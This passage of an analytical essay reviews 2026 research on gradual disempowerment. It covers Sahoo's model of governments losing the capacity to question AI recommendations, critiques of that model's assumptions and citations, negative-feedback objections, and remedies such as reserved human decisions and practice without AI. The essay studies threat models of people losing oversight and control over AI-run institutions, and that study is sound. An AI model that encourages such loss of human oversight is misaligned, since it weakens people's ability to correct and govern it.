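*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this problem for an economy. In the model, when people make an effort to learn something for their own use, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. Accurate AI advice leads people to make less effort, but it doesn't replace the general knowledge that effort would have produced. If people cut their effort readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears, even though everyone still gets good personal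 advice.

Once people's shared knowledge has collapsed, making AI slightly less accurate is not enough to restore it. According to a summary from MIT, the government would first have to suspend such AI until people had rebuilt their shared knowledge past the tipping point, and then permanently cap the AI's accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn would also make collapse less likely.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel calls the evidence partial and stresses that the model does not make catastrophe inevitable. A programmer who gets a good answer from a chatbot has less reason to post the question, so the decline fits the mechanism, but it does not show that programmers as a group know less.

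If a private assistant had settled each Robodebt victim's case, fewer of them might have shared the stories that pointed to a general fault.

### Fifteen to twenty years

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, gives a timeline for the loop in governments that use AI more capable than today's to allocate resources. In this scenario, the AI systems amplify whatever is attracting attention, so governments rush from one visible crisis to the next. Experts who work on slower problems leave or move to emergency work. Officials become less able to question the AI's recommendations and let it make more of the decisions.

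In the model, this capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as public registers where people can challenge decisions, extend that to 25 to 35 years, though a chart in the same paper shows about 25. Sahoo concludes that such safeguards only delay the loss, and that preventing it would require a much deeper redesign of government.

The central equation is simple. In words, with Sahoo's main values:

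next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

If officials delegate everything and never use their own judgement, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, leaving about 6% after 15 years.

The equation has no term for capacity to grow through learning, hiring or recovery from earlier losses, so any lasting delegation, however small, eventually reduces it to zero. Sahoo writes that institutions with high initial capacity can keep delegation in check, but under this equation even their capacity keeps declining unless they stop delegating completely. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full redesign.

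Sahoo tested the result with slower and faster decay. The point of no return came after 40 to 50 years in the slowest case and 8 to 12 years in the fastest. Sahoo takes the shared outcome as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but every version assumes decay without regrowth, which makes a different outcome very unlikely.

The decay rates come from studies of other things, such as private contractors taking over prisons and companies outsourcing work. For the 9% rate, Sahoo cites research by Lewandowsky and colleagues as showing that complex skills fade by 10 to 20% a month without practice. That paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about how people remember words for a few seconds, and it argues against decay.

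Sahoo's one historical test uses the US federal budget. By Sahoo's count, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. Sahoo describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, but those percentages cannot be right, because the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they don't measure officials' abilities, and AI was not allocating the budget in those years.

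The direction of change, the dates and the failure of ordinary safeguards all follow from the assumptions Sahoo built into the model. The model is useful because it states a worry precisely, but its predictions would be quite different if officials could relearn even a few per cent of their skills a year. It also covers the capacity of institutions rather than citizens, and a city's residents might lose theirs faster or slower than its officials.

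### Did the decline begin before AI?

In Sahoo's chain, people lose capacity because they delegate, but an earlier loss of capacity may also lead them to delegate. For example, someone who struggles to read a two-page notice from the council has a good reason to let AI read it. Americans were leaving clubs and associations decades before chatbots existed. The share of US adults in the lowest literacy levels of an international survey rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, and most of that period came before ChatGPT.

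If capacity was already falling, it starts from a lower level, even though the size of the gain may be the same. The workshop that needs 20 experienced people can survive losing ten if it starts with 60, but will close if it starts with 25. Models that start with healthy institutions may therefore underestimate the danger wherever there is a threshold.

An earlier decline also makes AI less responsible for what follows, and withdrawing AI delegates would not repair damage that had other causes. Literacy is also only a rough guide to civic capacity. The people who forced votes on data centres in 2026 lived in the same country, and they organised well enough to win nearly all of them.

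### What the loop leaves out

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment mostly leave out *negative feedback*, in which a change provokes a reaction against it. Jedlička examines the argument by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many moderate harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. Both describe *positive feedback*, in which each change encourages more of the same.

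Jedlička's examples of such reactions range from the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who believe AI is about to take over might regulate it, or fight over it, early enough to change what happens. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that happens before very advanced AI exists, because people expect the technology.

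The reaction may also differ between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China controls both the technology and what people may say about it. Jedlička therefore expects many paths, some ending in disempowerment, while Kulveit and colleagues expect a single global path.

Resistance lowers the gain, which is the number of further losses each loss causes. Suppose every ten residents who lose the ability to read a budget cause five more to lose it, but also alarm others enough that three learn to read one. The net gain is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the eventual loss is 75 residents instead of 120.

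Some evidence suggests that information can provoke such a reaction. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a survey experiment in which people read about the use of AI for routine government tasks. Those who read about its benefits trusted the government slightly more than those who read about work done by humans alone. Those who read about the tensions of delegating to AI trusted the government less and felt a greater loss of control. Yet even among those who read about work done by humans alone, 45.4% wanted the government to delegate more to AI. Many people would therefore welcome more delegation until somebody explains the drawbacks, and an experiment with short texts can't show whether the explanation would lead them to act.

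Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a different reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will adapt to it slowly, and that this will determine how quickly its effects appear. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and think societies have neglected *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that adoption lags decades behind invention in safety-critical fields.

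Their view is relevant to how fast the feedback loop runs, although they are not writing about gradual disempowerment. At a gain of 1, the city loses all its capable residents in ten rounds. That takes ten years if each round lasts one year, and fifty if councils take five years to approve each extension of the delegates' powers. Slow adoption gives negative feedback time to work, though it does not directly change the gain. The extra time matters when correcting a single fault can take years, as it did for the Dutch parents.

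### How defenders can answer

People who take gradual disempowerment seriously can accept much of this. Kulveit and colleagues give competition as part of the reason people would not notice and resist. A company that insists on human supervision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that goes without some of the benefits of AI may fall behind its rivals. Differences between countries would then be temporary, because the most powerful economies might be those whose people had given up the most control.

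They also argue that using one institution to protect people from another can move the problem instead of solving it. For example, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over how they understand the world.

The history of resistance can support either side. Jedlička concedes that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that suppressing an uprising can strengthen the existing order. The Luddites lost even though their country still needed workers. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, which here means expecting societies to correct themselves because the ones we know best did. A slow drift could continue for a long time before any unrest, and if people lost leverage or civic capacity in the meantime, their eventual reaction would be weaker.

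This last point best answers the negative-feedback objection, because resistance uses the same capacity that delegation may erode. For example, the three residents who learn to read a budget need somebody to teach them. But the answer works only for losses that people don't notice early. Job losses and higher electricity bills are easy to notice, and people have already organised against both.

The view that change will be slower is harder to rebut for governments than for individuals. A council may need years to adopt AI delegates, while a resident can ask a chatbot about her ballot immediately. But institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to correct it, as Amsterdam's outdated software suggests.

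### Does gradual disempowerment need civic erosion?

The argument that Kulveit and colleagues make rests on people losing leverage, as in Verrin, and does not need them to lose any skill.

They come closest to discussing skill loss when they describe what they call *anticipatory disinvestment*. People and companies stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over, even before it can. An eighteen-year-old might never learn to read a budget because she assumes a delegate will always do it for her. This expectation could start the loop before the city had delegated anything.

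What civic erosion adds is a reason why people might fail to act while they still have leverage. The hypothesis needs two things to go wrong:

chance of gradual disempowerment = chance that AI leaves institutions with little need for people × chance that people then fail to protect their influence

Suppose, for illustration, that the first chance is 50% and the second is 40%, which multiplied together give 20%. If civic erosion raised the second chance to 60%, the result would be 30%. Erosion matters most when the outcome is in doubt. If people would almost certainly fail anyway, because competition was too strong or machines could put down any protest, losing their civic skills would hardly change the odds.

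Civic erosion alone leads to something less severe, as in Korda, where people have lost much of their self-government but the state still has good reason to keep them fed, educated and reasonably content.

It also matters whether people lose their leverage or their skills first. If they lose their leverage first, they can use their skills to campaign for legal protection while elections still count. If they lose their skills first, they may not realise what they are giving up when the government starts to automate its police and tax offices. Delegating collective decisions early, while AI still cannot do most jobs, makes people more likely to lose their skills first.

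### Ways to break the loop

A city can keep the gain below 1 without cutting every link. Remedies help most when the loop is strong. In the example, halving a gain of 1 reduces the eventual loss from all 600 capable residents to 120, while halving a gain of 0.1 reduces it by only about four.

| Remedy | Link it acts on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reserved for people | Stops lower capacity from leading to more delegation, in those matters | Sahoo's simulation, which assumes the benefit |
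| Regular citizens' assemblies | Replace some of the practice that delegation removes | Experiments find gains in knowledge, with mixed results for confidence |
| Delegations that expire | Stop delegation from continuing by default | Mainly reasoning |
| Practice without AI | Weakens the link from delegation to lost skill | A simulation, experiments with hints, and a precedent in aviation |

Sahoo wants some important decisions to require human deliberation even if AI would decide better, because the ability to deliberate fades with disuse. The imaginary city could reserve its largest project each year for a vote without delegates. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps, since people have more reason to get around a rule when following it means forgoing more benefit. A city risks less by reserving one playground than a country does by keeping AI out of its army, so the rule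 may last longer in local politics.

Assemblies give good practice to few people. A city with 100,000 adults that seated 50 new members a year would need 2,000 years to include everyone. After ten years, though, it could have a reserve of 500 people who had questioned experts and argued over a public decision. That would be useful if oversight depends more on having a few capable people in every neighbourhood than on having a capable majority. But the members would have to stay in touch, and organisers would have to recruit beyond the people who already run local affairs.

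An expiry date would make each resident decide every year whether to use her delegate again. This might bring back people who had merely forgotten that they could vote themselves, but residents might also renew without thinking. A stronger version would let the delegate continue only after its owner had ranked a few projects herself and seen where its rankings differed from hers. She would get a little practice, and the city would learn how accurate the delegates were.

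Practice without AI has the most evidence behind it, though little of that evidence comes from politics. In the Turkish school experiment, giving students hints instead of answers prevented most of the harm. The US aviation regulator recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight. Park and colleagues simulated a similar rule for a very capable AI. Simulated people who did a fifth of their tasks without it kept a capability of 0.31, compared with 0.16 under no rule. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it is still less than a third of the maximum. Doing two-fifths of tasks without AI raised capability to 0.53.

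The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. Park and colleagues cite research in which airline pilots kept most of their skill at handling the controls but got worse at the thinking that automation usually did for them. Filling in a ballot by hand once a year would be like handling the controls. To keep the abilities they need for oversight, residents would also have to read the proposals, look for errors and argue with people who disagree.

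The city could do this by switching off its delegates every fourth spring. Newcomers could learn from residents who remembered how the budget used to work, and the workshop would have a reason to stay open. The city would also find out how much capacity it had left. Sahoo suggests watching how often people challenge an AI's recommendations, but a fall in challenges could mean either that the system had improved or that nobody could judge it any more. A spring without delegates would help show which had happened, if the city held it while enough people still knew what to do.
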